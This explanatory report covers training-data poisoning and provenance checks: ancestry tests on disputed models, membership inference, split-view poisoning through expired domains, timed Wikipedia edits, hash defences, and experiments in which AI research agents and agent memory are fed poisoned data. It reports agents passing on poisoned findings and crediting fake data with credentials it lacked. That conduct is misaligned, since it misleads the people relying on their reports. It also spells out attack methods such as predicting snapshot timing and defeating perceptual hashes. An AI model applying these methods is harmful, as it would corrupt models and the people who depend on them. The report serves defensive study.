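On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights, which relate words to each other, varied in each layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer results. Zhang (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reports that the group also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code.

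Huawei's research lab replied the next day that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived.

Bin Adil and Aamir point out that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure, so a correlation of 0.927 is unusually high but weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Estimating the false-positive rate would require measuring how often unrelated models of similar design score above 0.9. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but that isn't evidence that it reused the weights. No neutral party has settled the dispute.

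A Korean case in January 2026 shows how a poor choice of statistic can mislead. Ko Suk-hyun, head of Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned its Solar Open 100B model from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. According to KoreaTechDesk, he had found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called this a statistical illusion. He told Digital Today that these weights make up about 0.0004% of the model and that cosine similarity was the wrong measure.

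Kim had a point about the measure, because cosine similarity is high for any two lists of positive numbers that stay close to their average. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 99%, but their correlation, which compares only how the numbers vary around their averages, is −0.5. A score of 96.8% therefore means little without the scores of unrelated models for comparison. It also doesn't prove that Upstage trained from scratch, and the company held an on-site meeting to let others verify its account.

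In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, confirmed that its Composer 2 model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which it had not mentioned at launch. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn had discovered the link by routing Cursor's traffic through his own computer, where he found the model's identifier in plain text. No statistical test was involved. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). That may be a fair description of how much work Cursor did, but an ML-BOM would still have to list Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor.

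The result of an ancestry test is best used as a reason to ask the developer for evidence. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another such test, warns that false matches can cause legal and reputational harm, and advises against relying on the test's scores alone.

### Testing for particular training data

In membership inference, a tester tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this could work on commercial classifiers. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. For language models the difference in confidence can be very small, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites research showing that the accuracy of membership inference falls towards random guessing as the training set grows.

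A very weak test can still be useful on a large collection. Suppose a test flags 52% of the documents a model trained on and 48% of those it didn't. If an author thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used one particular essay, a flag raises that to only 52%. But the small difference adds up over many documents:

| Documents tested | Expected flags if the developer didn't use them | Expected flags if it did | Gap in standard deviations |
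|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 52 | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 4,800 | 5,200 | 8 |

The table assumes that errors on different documents are independent. With 10,000 documents, the author could be almost certain about the collection while knowing very little about any single essay.

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular set of texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) gives the example of a writer who suspects that a developer trained on their books. A trusted third party, such as law enforcement, gets access to the model's internal scores and compares those for the books with those for similar text that can't have been in the training data, such as unpublished chapters. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the comparison text has to stay secret, because a developer who got hold of it could train on it and remove the difference in scores.

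*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* proposes a method that needs only the model's answers, but it stops working if the developer used less than half of the dataset. The paper argues that such cases no longer suit dataset inference. They still matter a great deal to someone checking a training record, since a developer may well have filtered out most of a dataset and trained on the rest.

### Whether such a test counts as proof

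The calculation above depends on the 48% figure, which is very hard to establish. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure the false-positive rate properly. A tester would need a version of the same model trained without the disputed data, and retraining a large model is far too expensive.

Testers often use other text as a substitute, but it may differ in ways that affect the result. For example, a newspaper might compare its old articles with ones it published after the model's training ended. The new articles mention people and events that weren't in the training data, so the model will predict them less accurately even if its developer never used the old ones. The test might flag 52% of the old articles whether or not the developer trained on them. With 5,200 flags in 10,000 articles,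 the newspaper would wrongly conclude that it had overwhelming evidence that the developer had used its articles, and testing more of them would only make it more confident.

Near-copies cause a similar problem. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests often flag records that closely resemble training data but weren't part of it. They describe an auditor who presents such a test in court, where the accused company shows how often it wrongly flags similar records.

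Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on particular data. The first uses canaries, which are random strings that an owner plants in their data. A publisher could generate 1,000 strings, put one on its website and keep the other 999 secret. If the model had not trained on the published string, there would be only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would rate that string the most probable. The second is a watermark, which works in a similar way but spreads a subtle pattern through the text. The third is getting the model to reproduce the data itself. A long word-for-word passage is strong evidence that the model trained on that text, though perhaps on a copy from another website.

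Their objection is convincing for most text already online. It is weaker if an author randomly held back some of their work before publishing the rest, because the two parts should then be equally predictable to a model that saw neither. But like canaries, this requires the author to plan ahead.

### Checking a bill of materials

These tests are best at exposing a hidden ancestor. Anyone can check a claim that an open model was trained from scratch by comparing its weights with those of likely parents, and ordinary fine-tuning would show up clearly. A false claim to descend from a respected model is a little harder to expose. The developer would need to explain a high p-value, but it could also mean that they had shuffled or rebuilt the layers. A missing step between two related models is the hardest to expose, because the tests can't distinguish parents from siblings.

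Tests can also sometimes detect that a model was trained on a different dataset from the one documented. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a probable example by accident. According to its documentation, the open model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large text collection, but its outputs matched the training order of the original Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers often use this model to study training, and the mistake had apparently gone unnoticed.

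They could find it only because Pythia's developers had published both datasets and their order. If a developer keeps its training data secret, a tester first has to suspect a particular dataset and then find comparable text that the model hasn't seen. Even a sound positive result may not prove that the record is incomplete, because the same web pages often appear in several datasets, including ones the developer did list.

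The tests are of almost no use for finding a few poisoned files. An auditor can't run them without the files. Even with all 250 poisoned documents from an attack like the one Souly and colleagues tested, and the true false-positive rate, the expected gap on the 52% test above would be only 1.3 standard deviations. An auditor who had the documents would do better to type in the trigger and see what the model does.

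Ancestry tests become more useful once somebody has found a backdoor in a widely used base model. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their test to find other models built from a faulty one, including those with no record of that origin. The test misses 10–20% of descendants, so an organisation that has the models' weights should compare the weights instead. It would then have to try the trigger on each match, because later training may have removed the backdoor.

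## Hash checks against poisoned web data

Tests on a finished model rarely reveal a few poisoned files, so developers have to keep such files out of the training data. Hash checks can do this for one attack, in which somebody replaces a file after a dataset's maintainer has listed it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described the attack, estimated its cost and proposed the defence. The prices and percentages below date from 2022 and 2023, but any dataset built like those in the paper still has the same weakness.

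### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Many large image datasets store the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION, lists more than five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on the dataset has to download each image from the site that hosts it, perhaps years after the dataset's maintainer saw it.

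Suppose a dataset lists the address of a photo of a loaf on a bakery's website, with the caption "rye bread". If the bakery closes and stops paying for its domain name, anybody can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who then downloads the dataset gets that picture with the caption "rye bread". The list hasn't changed, so a hash of it still matches and a signature on it is still valid. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content.

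The team looked for abandoned domains in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if four lookups, made from two data centres in May and August 2022, all failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. An attacker who spent $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost about $60 a year.

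The revised paper also has a table with somewhat lower minimums for the same ten datasets, from 0.01% to 0.61%. It adds three datasets that came out after the team's warning.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share buyable for $1,000 | Cryptographic hash of each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, from version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
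| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No |
| LAION-5B (three datasets) | 2022 | 0.29–0.55% | 0.01–0.02% | Added after the warning |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09–0.24% | 0.01–0.02% | No |

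An attacker can buy control of a larger percentage of an older dataset because more site owners have let their domains lapse, but new datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already buy enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed while its maintainers spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

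They also tested whether so few images could do harm. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter label a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded over 90% of the time. An attacker who buys a domain can't edit the captions, so the team had to look for images that already had suitable ones. The domains hosting those images cost $1,000 in total. The $60 would buy more than enough images, but possibly none with suitable captions.

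### Publishing a hash for every image

The defence has three steps:

1. While building the list, the maintainer computes the SHA-256 hash of each image and stores it next to the address.
2. Whoever downloads the dataset later hashes each image as it arrives.
3. If the two hashes differ, the downloader discards the image.

Someone who buys a bakery's web domain can replace a picture that a dataset links to, but can't feasibly make a different picture with the same hash as the original. A downloader that checks each image against its recorded hash will therefore reject the replacement before it reaches the training set. This is the clearest case of an integrity record blocking a known poisoning route. The hashes for all of LAION-5B would take up less than 200 gigabytes, so storage isn't an obstacle.

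The main drawback of hash checks is lost data. Websites shrink images, crop them and convert them to newer formats, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss using the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A downloader that rejected every mismatch would therefore keep a third of the original dataset and discard 1.8 million images that had changed.

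An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 images in that dataset, based on the minimum in the table. The check would discard nearly 700 images for each of those. Some would be no loss, because the site now shows an advertisement or an "image not found" picture, but most are probably the same photo in a slightly different file. That is a large loss for a dataset of three million images. A developer using LAION-5B might accept it more easily, since almost two billion images would remain if a third still matched, though the actual share may be quite different.

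A developer could reduce the loss by also checking who owns the domain. If an image has changed but the domain has had the same owner since before the maintainer made the list, the change is probably harmless and the developer could keep the image. This check would miss hacked sites and owners who turned malicious, and looking up millions of domains would take time. Nobody seems to have tested it as a filter, although Carlini and colleagues looked for changes in both image and ownership when they searched for real attacks.

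The check also depends on when the maintainer computed the hashes. LAION (2024) reports computing those for LAION-5B in March 2023, after Carlini and colleagues' study and some time after the dataset's release. Unless LAION worked from saved copies, the hash for any image replaced before then would match the replacement instead of the original.

### Why tolerant hashes don't solve the problem

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of what an image looks like rather than of its exact bytes. A photo and a slightly smaller copy have the same or nearly the same hash, so a downloader could keep most images whose changes are harmless. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes.

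An attacker can exploit the tolerance of perceptual hashes. A small change to a picture usually changes its perceptual hash slightly or not at all, so the attacker can run the hash function on their own computer and adjust the pixels little by little until the poisoned picture has the same hash as the bakery's loaf. This method doesn't work against SHA-256, because gradual changes bring the picture no closer to a given hash. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers fooled perceptual hashes, and conclude that switching to them "would not meaningfully prevent" the attack.

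Deciding how much change to allow is also hard. The team compared the images in LAION-400M with copies they downloaded about five months later, using an AI model to score how similar each pair was. They counted an image as modified if its pair scored below 0.99 out of 1, and found 175 million modified images, over 40% of the dataset. A looser limit would flag fewer harmless images but let an attacker make larger changes without being flagged.

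Perceptual hashes are a reasonable way to remove advertisements and broken images, but they can't stop an attacker who knows the downloader uses them.

### Who publishes the hashes and who checks them

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six added SHA-256 hashes of the images: the two Conceptual Captions datasets, LAION-400M and the three that make up LAION-5B. One release of LAION-5B already had hashes of each address and caption, but these couldn't reveal a replaced image.

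LAION describes its image hashes as MD5, not SHA-256. MD5 should still stop someone who buys a lapsed domain from swapping in a different image undetected, but it won't stop someone who prepared both images in advance to have the same hash. DVC has the same weakness.

Published hashes often go unchecked. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes long before the study, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. Most people download the larger datasets with img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The team added an option to img2dataset that compares each image with the published hash.

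That option is off by default. The documentation, PyPI's *img2dataset*, suggests it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the images it drops are still good. The program saves a SHA-256 hash of every original image with the caption, so a team that skipped the check could in principle do it later if the published hashes were also SHA-256. LAION's are apparently MD5, and the team can't compute MD5 hashes of the originals afterward because the program normally shrinks each image before saving it and doesn't keep the original file.

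Strict checking can remove a lot of data, so leaving it off is understandable. A better default would be to compare the hashes whenever a dataset includes them and report how many images don't match. Users would then know that something had changed and could decide what to discard.

LAION's hashes keep unknown images out of a training set assembled from its links only if the person assembling it turns the check on, so LAION overstates the protection when it says, without that condition, that the hashes ensure it.

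The hashes have also helped LAION remove links to illegal images. In December 2023, it withdrew LAION-5B after Stanford researchers reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse images. It then compared its stored hashes with about 16 million supplied by child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them. This check would have missed a resized copy of a known image. LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

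### Bad edits in Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia poses a different problem. Its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, distributes the articles themselves in regular snapshots, with MD5 and SHA-1 hashes. Wikimedia's *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024) tells users to check these hashes for corrupted files. The hashes can't reveal a bad edit that was already on the page when Wikimedia copied it. Even if a volunteer removes the edit from the website five minutes later, it stays in the snapshot, which still matches its hash.

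Ordinary vandalism seldom gets in this way, because volunteers often remove it within minutes. An attacker does better by editing an article just before Wikimedia copies it, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. When they studied English Wikipedia, a snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran side by side, each working through its own block of articles in numerical order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach an article:

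expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the snapshot program copied an article 9 hours and 20 minutes into the last snapshot, it would probably copy it at the same point in the next one. Wikimedia published the start times, and an attacker could estimate when the article was last copied by checking which edits were included and which just missed the snapshot. The team estimated that an attacker could usually predict the next copy to within an hour. About 32% of the reversals they studied took more than an hour.

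Putting these together, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Wikipedia would soon block anyone who tried to edit every article, so the figure is more useful as the average chance that a well-timed edit succeeds. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need around 3,800 edits. The estimate is cautious in counting an edit as a failure whenever its timing is in doubt, but it assumes that Wikipedia doesn't limit or block the attacker. The team made no real edits to test it.

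Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because their snapshots are shorter and more predictable. The chance was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages studied than in English, and reached 25.3% in one.

#### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to reverse a bad edit, which gives

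1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

as the share of articles protected (the paper has 89.5%). However, this leaves about 10% exposed, which is more than the 6.5% an attacker could supposedly manage with no defence at all. The two figures rest on different assumptions, because the 6.5% is a deliberate underestimate and the 10% isn't. Random order should still help, but these numbers don't show by how much.

The other remedy is for Wikimedia to hold the snapshot for a day after copying the articles and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. On English Wikipedia, allowing a day for review instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, cutting the number that get through by a factor of five. Delay is the better remedy because it also catches vandalism that is in the snapshot only by chance.

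Both calculations use only edits that somebody eventually reversed. An edit that nobody notices doesn't appear in the data, and a day's delay won't stop it. Stoner describes making such an edit in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*. In early 2025 he paid about $12 for a domain, posted a press release announcing that he had won a nonexistent world championship of the card game 6 Nimmt!, and cited it in the game's Wikipedia article. The claim stayed up until he wrote about it in 2026, when somebody removed it within minutes. Several chatbots repeated the claim after finding it through web search, so the case doesn't show that any model learned it in training.

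Developers can filter Wikipedia data themselves without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce a delay. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so they can take a month-old snapshot, look up which edits volunteers have since reversed, and remove those edits before training.

### What has changed at Wikimedia and Common Crawl

In January 2026, Wikimedia (2026) began publishing snapshots from a new system and stopped producing mid-month snapshots. The new system collects edits in a large table instead of visiting the articles one after another. Wikimedia decided to update the table daily because hourly updates took too long, and a separate program looks for missed edits.

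The old formula for predicting when Wikimedia copies each article therefore shouldn't work on the new files, but they aren't necessarily safer. If the system now uses one cut-off time for every article, an attacker has to work out only one time. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 measurements. Wikimedia recommended the new files as more stable, and its announced changes didn't include random order or a delay for review. The old system also still produces a file of current articles, an obvious choice for anyone who wants Wikipedia's text without its full history.

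Common Crawl is a much more important source of training text than Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Its September 2026 crawl contained 2.17 billion pages. Common Crawl distributes saved pages rather than a list of addresses, so the saved copy doesn't change if somebody buys the domain after the crawl. Split-view poisoning is therefore mostly a threat to image datasets, and much less of one to language models trained on text from Common Crawl.

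Common Crawl (2025) announced that it would publish hashes of its crawls on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. Anyone could then check a copy of the data, even one from a third party such as a reseller. Common Crawl expected to finish later in 2025, but it is unclear whether it did.

Hash checks wouldn't help against planted comments. Carlini and colleagues point out that a general web crawl has no trusted earlier copy to compare with and no editors to reverse bad changes. They suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. A language model could also rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

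Fixed archives also make poisoned data harder to remove. According to PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, Common Crawl says it can't edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity. If somebody finds poisoned data in an old crawl, each developer has to filter it out of their own copy.

### Has anyone done this?

Nobody has publicly documented a real attack that used expired domains or timed Wikipedia edits to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues searched for expired-domain attacks by looking for domains that had changed both owners and images. Among the sites with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions, they found one such domain, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and found nothing malicious.

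The search is only moderately reassuring. It covered a tiny fraction of the at least 4.1 million domains in LAION-400M that had a modified image, and it is now several years old. An attacker who needed 1,000 images could also have spread them over many small sites.

Some people do want to poison training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group for this purpose that attracted 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But this, like Stoner's championship, affected a system that reads search results, and isn't evidence that anyone altered a trained model.

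The real cases that do involve training data happened differently. In the DeepSeek case, the text was malicious before the company collected it. Brandizzi reports in *The Digital Poisoners* finding material from a Russian propaganda network in curated training datasets, including text in Ukrainian and Slovak. One researcher's search is weak evidence, and finding propaganda in a dataset doesn't prove that it changed a model's answers. But if the network published the material on its own websites, a hash check would have accepted all of it.

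## Experiments that use provenance to reject or trace poisoned data

A hash check can reject a file that has changed, but not one that was bad from the start. To catch the second kind, a developer needs evidence about the data itself. A record of origin lets the developer apply that evidence more widely, because if one sensor, user account or website has supplied bad data, everything else from the same source is suspect. Several experiments have tested defences of this kind, but they define provenance differently. Some assume a tamper-proof record of origin, while others use only download counts.

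### Removing whole sources

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, described what they believed was the first defence to use provenance to filter training data. It needs a record of where each example came from and a small set of examples that the developer already trusts:

1. Group the untrusted examples by source, such as the device that recorded them.
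2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except the first source's data.
3. Test both models on the trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the source does better, discard that source's data permanently.
5. Repeat with the next source.

Grouping examples by source helps because one poisoned example barely changes a model, while a hundred from the same device may change it noticeably. It also requires less retraining than an earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which tested examples individually and so had to retrain the model at least once for each.

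The team tested the defence on support vector machines, simple classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. In the first experiment, ten honest devices supplied correct data and two dishonest ones supplied 200 poisoned points, which lowered accuracy by about 20% when left in. The defence started to help once the developer had 120 trusted points. With 280, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on clean data.

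The results were less consistent when the team varied the share of dishonest devices. This table shows average accuracy in one of three series of runs. With two classes, 50% is no better than random guessing.

| Dishonest devices | No defence | RONI | Grouping by source | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
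| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Grouping by source did much better than RONI when the attack was severe. When only 10% of devices were dishonest, grouping did worse than no defence, probably because it threw out honest devices. The jump to 83.3% at the halfway point is hard to explain and may be noise. In another experiment, with more data per device, neither defence helped once half the devices were dishonest.

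A second attack, on a model that distinguished handwritten fours from zeros, gave similar results. But the developer had 120 trusted examples, as many as were in the training set, and could have trained on those instead.

Baracaldo and colleagues also proposed a version for developers with no trusted data. The developer splits each source's data into a training half and a testing half. In a small simulation, removing a poisoned source from the training half improved the model, but its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the testing half still contained false labels from the same source. When the team removed those too, accuracy rose to 93%, showing that the source was poisoned. The developer needs a record of each example's source to know which test examples to remove. The team illustrated this version but left a fuller evaluation for later.

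These experiments used simulated origin records. The team assigned data points to imaginary devices, had each device supply either only good data or only poisoned data, and assumed that nobody could falsify the assignments. A real attacker could mix good data with bad to make a device look useful.

The method would also help little against the backdoors that worry language-model developers, because it identifies sources that lower accuracy, and backdoors usually don't. It also requires one training run per source, so a developer with 1,000 sources would have to train about 1,000 models. It makes more sense for a small model that a company regularly retrains on sensor readings or customer reports.

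### A provenance audit for research agents

The largest recent experiment concerns AI agents that find and analyse data online. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) asked whether someone could plant a false finding in science by uploading an altered copy of a public dataset. An honest researcher's agent might then find the copy, analyse it and report the false result.

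The researchers chose five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and birth rates in Europe, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each topic, they made two poisoned datasets that pushed the conclusion in opposite directions. The original hiring data, for example, ended in 2021 and showed that employers called back majority applicants more often than minority applicants, with no significant recent change in the gap. One poisoned copy added invented later studies in which the gap grew, and the other added invented studies in which it shrank. Each poisoned copy also came with a misleading description.

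The team put the copies in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, and made them look public to the agents. One author poisoned the data and another wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) each received three versions of every request, from a single neutral sentence to a detailed call for critical analysis. With five repetitions, this came to 450 runs.

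The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% they reported poisoned findings without any caveat, which the team counted as full success for the attacker. In another 9.78% they reported the findings with a caveat or some suspicion. Full success ranged from 31.3% for Codex to 62.0% for Gemini. Neither direction of poisoning worked significantly better than the other.

Agents flagged a problem in only 27 of the 450 runs and suspected deliberate manipulation in four of those. Some claimed the fake data had credentials it lacked. One agent reported that a poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study (one whose researchers had published their plan in advance). Others criticised the genuine dataset because of a claim in the fake one's description that the genuine data was flawed.

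More critical requests reduced the share of runs with a poisoned conclusion, from 61% with the shortest request to 27% with the most critical one, though not by making agents better at spotting poison. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the drop to agents not downloading the dataset, but that can't explain all of it, because downloads only fell from 91% to 77%. Among runs that did download it, the rate of poisoned conclusions still halved, from about 68% to 35%. Judging by the team's logs, one reason may be that agents often dropped the data as unsuitable for the methods in the request.

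#### What the audit changed

The team then ran another 450 tests, using the shortest request under three conditions. In the first, the agents had no extra instructions. In the second, the instructions gave them the persona of an honest, statistically rigorous scientist. In the third, they had the persona and also carried out an audit with five parts:

- look for credible papers that use the dataset;
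- check signs of popularity, such as stars and downloads;
- look for statistical anomalies, such as impossible values;
- compare the data with other datasets on the same subject;
- consider whether somebody might have manipulated it.

| Outcome | No extra instructions | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| The attack succeeded fully or partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
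| The agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Full success fell sharply, to 16.67% with the persona alone and to zero with the audit. The agent raised false alarms about genuine datasets in only three of the 150 audited runs (2%), each time advising against using the dataset because it contained anomalies.

Even with no successes in 150 runs, the attack could still succeed despite the audit up to about 2% of the time. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 150 tries. The 2% limit is a little too low, because the runs reused the same ten poisoned datasets, and another dataset made by a different attacker might have worked better. The attacker also prepared the data without trying to pass the audit. Agents still used the poisoned data in 40% of audited runs, though they usually kept it out of their findings or warned the reader about it.

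The audit used "provenance" loosely, without checking a signature, comparing a hash or asking the original publisher. Two of the five parts, papers and popularity, are indirect evidence of a dataset's reputation, and popularity is easy to fake. Three of the four sites count downloads by the dataset's own uploader.

Conflicts with other datasets were the strongest predictor of a high-risk verdict, followed by statistical anomalies, with papers and popularity well behind. The team calculated this by comparing the agent's score on each part with its overall verdict, so the ranking shows which parts the agents gave most weight to. Finding out which parts help detect poisoned data would require repeating the experiment with one part removed at a time.

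A signed record might have helped in a different way, by showing that the uploader wasn't the original publisher, but only if the agent knew whose signature to expect. A hash alone would be less useful for the hiring and traffic datasets, because the poisoned copies were presented as updates with newer data, and a genuine update also has a new hash.

The bigger reason for caution is that nobody trained a model on this data. The agents retrieved a table and analysed it, and the attacker had to change the table's overall trend to change the agents' conclusion. Such a change is likely to show up in averages or in a comparison with another table. A backdoor doesn't require one, and the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used were far too small a share of the training data to affect any summary statistic. The audit is a good idea for agents that look up data, but the experiment provides little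 evidence about whether similar checks would protect a training corpus.

### What a correct label is worth

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested how much a reliable record of where every piece of text came from would help a developer against poisoned data. The test used an AI agent's memory, where software stores past conversations and retrieves relevant parts when the user asks something. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the memory software, called Aegis.

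Aegis labels each memory with a trust level based on how it arrived. The user's conversations get a fairly high level, while web pages and the output of other programs count as untrusted. The label is a coarse record of origin, and the study assumed that an attacker couldn't change it.

In the attack, a language model wrote three short exchanges containing a false answer to each of 120 questions from a standard memory test. For example, if the user had 20 Spotify playlists, the false number was 15. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the total, and they cut the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 85% to 30%. The software's content filter was good at catching hidden instructions, but it couldn't stop any of these memories because the only thing wrong with them was that they were untrue.

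Aegis can also use the trust label when it decides which memories to retrieve. Leaving out three smaller terms, its formula is

score = w_s × similarity to the question + w_t × trust.

The trust value is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted text. An untrusted memory therefore ranks above a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t ÷ w_s. With the software's default weights this margin was

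0.7 × 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175.

The false memories used the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the real evidence. The default setting therefore raised accuracy only from 30% to 31.7%. Increasing the weight on trust to 0.35, with similarity weighted at 0.45, widened the margin to 0.544.

Karunanidhi then tried the heavier weighting on two further sets of memories, in which the label no longer separated false memories from true ones:

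| Memories labelled untrusted | Correct answers, ignoring trust | Correct answers, heavier weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false ones | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false ones and many harmless ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The true ones that contained the answers (no attack) | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The second row makes the defence look better than it is, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so pushing them out of the way also removed irrelevant material. In the third row, the defence did far more damage than the attack. It hid every memory that contained an answer, and the agent nearly always replied that it didn't know.

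In all three cases, the labels correctly recorded how the text had arrived, but not whether it was true. Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this formula both resists the attack and keeps useful untrusted text. He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built or tested this.

This experiment covered one attack on one product, and the attacker did not try to beat the defence. It also involved retrieval rather than training. But someone who filters training data by origin faces a similar choice, because unsigned web pages contain both the poison and most of the useful text. Karunanidhi's proposed limit would work poorly for training data, because capping untrusted text at, say, 10% of a corpus leaves plenty of room for an attack that needs only 250 documents.

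### Tracing an attack back to the data

Origin records may be more useful after an attack, when investigators know what the model did wrong and want to find out why. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, showed how to get from a single misclassified input to the training examples responsible:

1. Estimate how each training example affects the model's final layer, and use this to split the examples into two groups.
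2. Make the model forget one group, by briefly fine-tuning it to treat all answers to those examples as equally likely.
3. Try the attack again. If it works at least as well as before, the forgotten group is innocent and the investigator sets it aside.
4. Split the remaining examples and repeat until no more innocent groups turn up.

In one test, the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer started at 0.09, so it was giving that answer with high confidence. Making the model forget a group of clean examples lowered the loss to 0.02. Making it forget a group of poisoned examples raised the loss to 6.91, and the attack no longer worked.

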